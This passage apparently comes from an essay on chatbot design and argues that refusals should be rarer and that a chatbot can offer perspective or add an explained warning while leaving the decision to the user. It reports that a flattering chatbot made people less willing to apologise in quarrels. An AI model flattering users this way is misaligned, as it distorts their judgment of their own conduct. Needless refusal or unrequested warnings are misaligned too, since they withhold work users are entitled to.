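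Many requests fall in between, such as those about quarrels, where a flattering chatbot made people less willing to apologise. The chatbot could tell the user how the other person might see the quarrel and leave the decision to her, which respects her choice and still gives the other person some weight. Refusals should be rarer, because a user can't easily argue with a rule she had no part in making. In the blender case, instead of refusing, the chatbot could write reply B and explain why it included the warning. The user could still delete the warning before posting.
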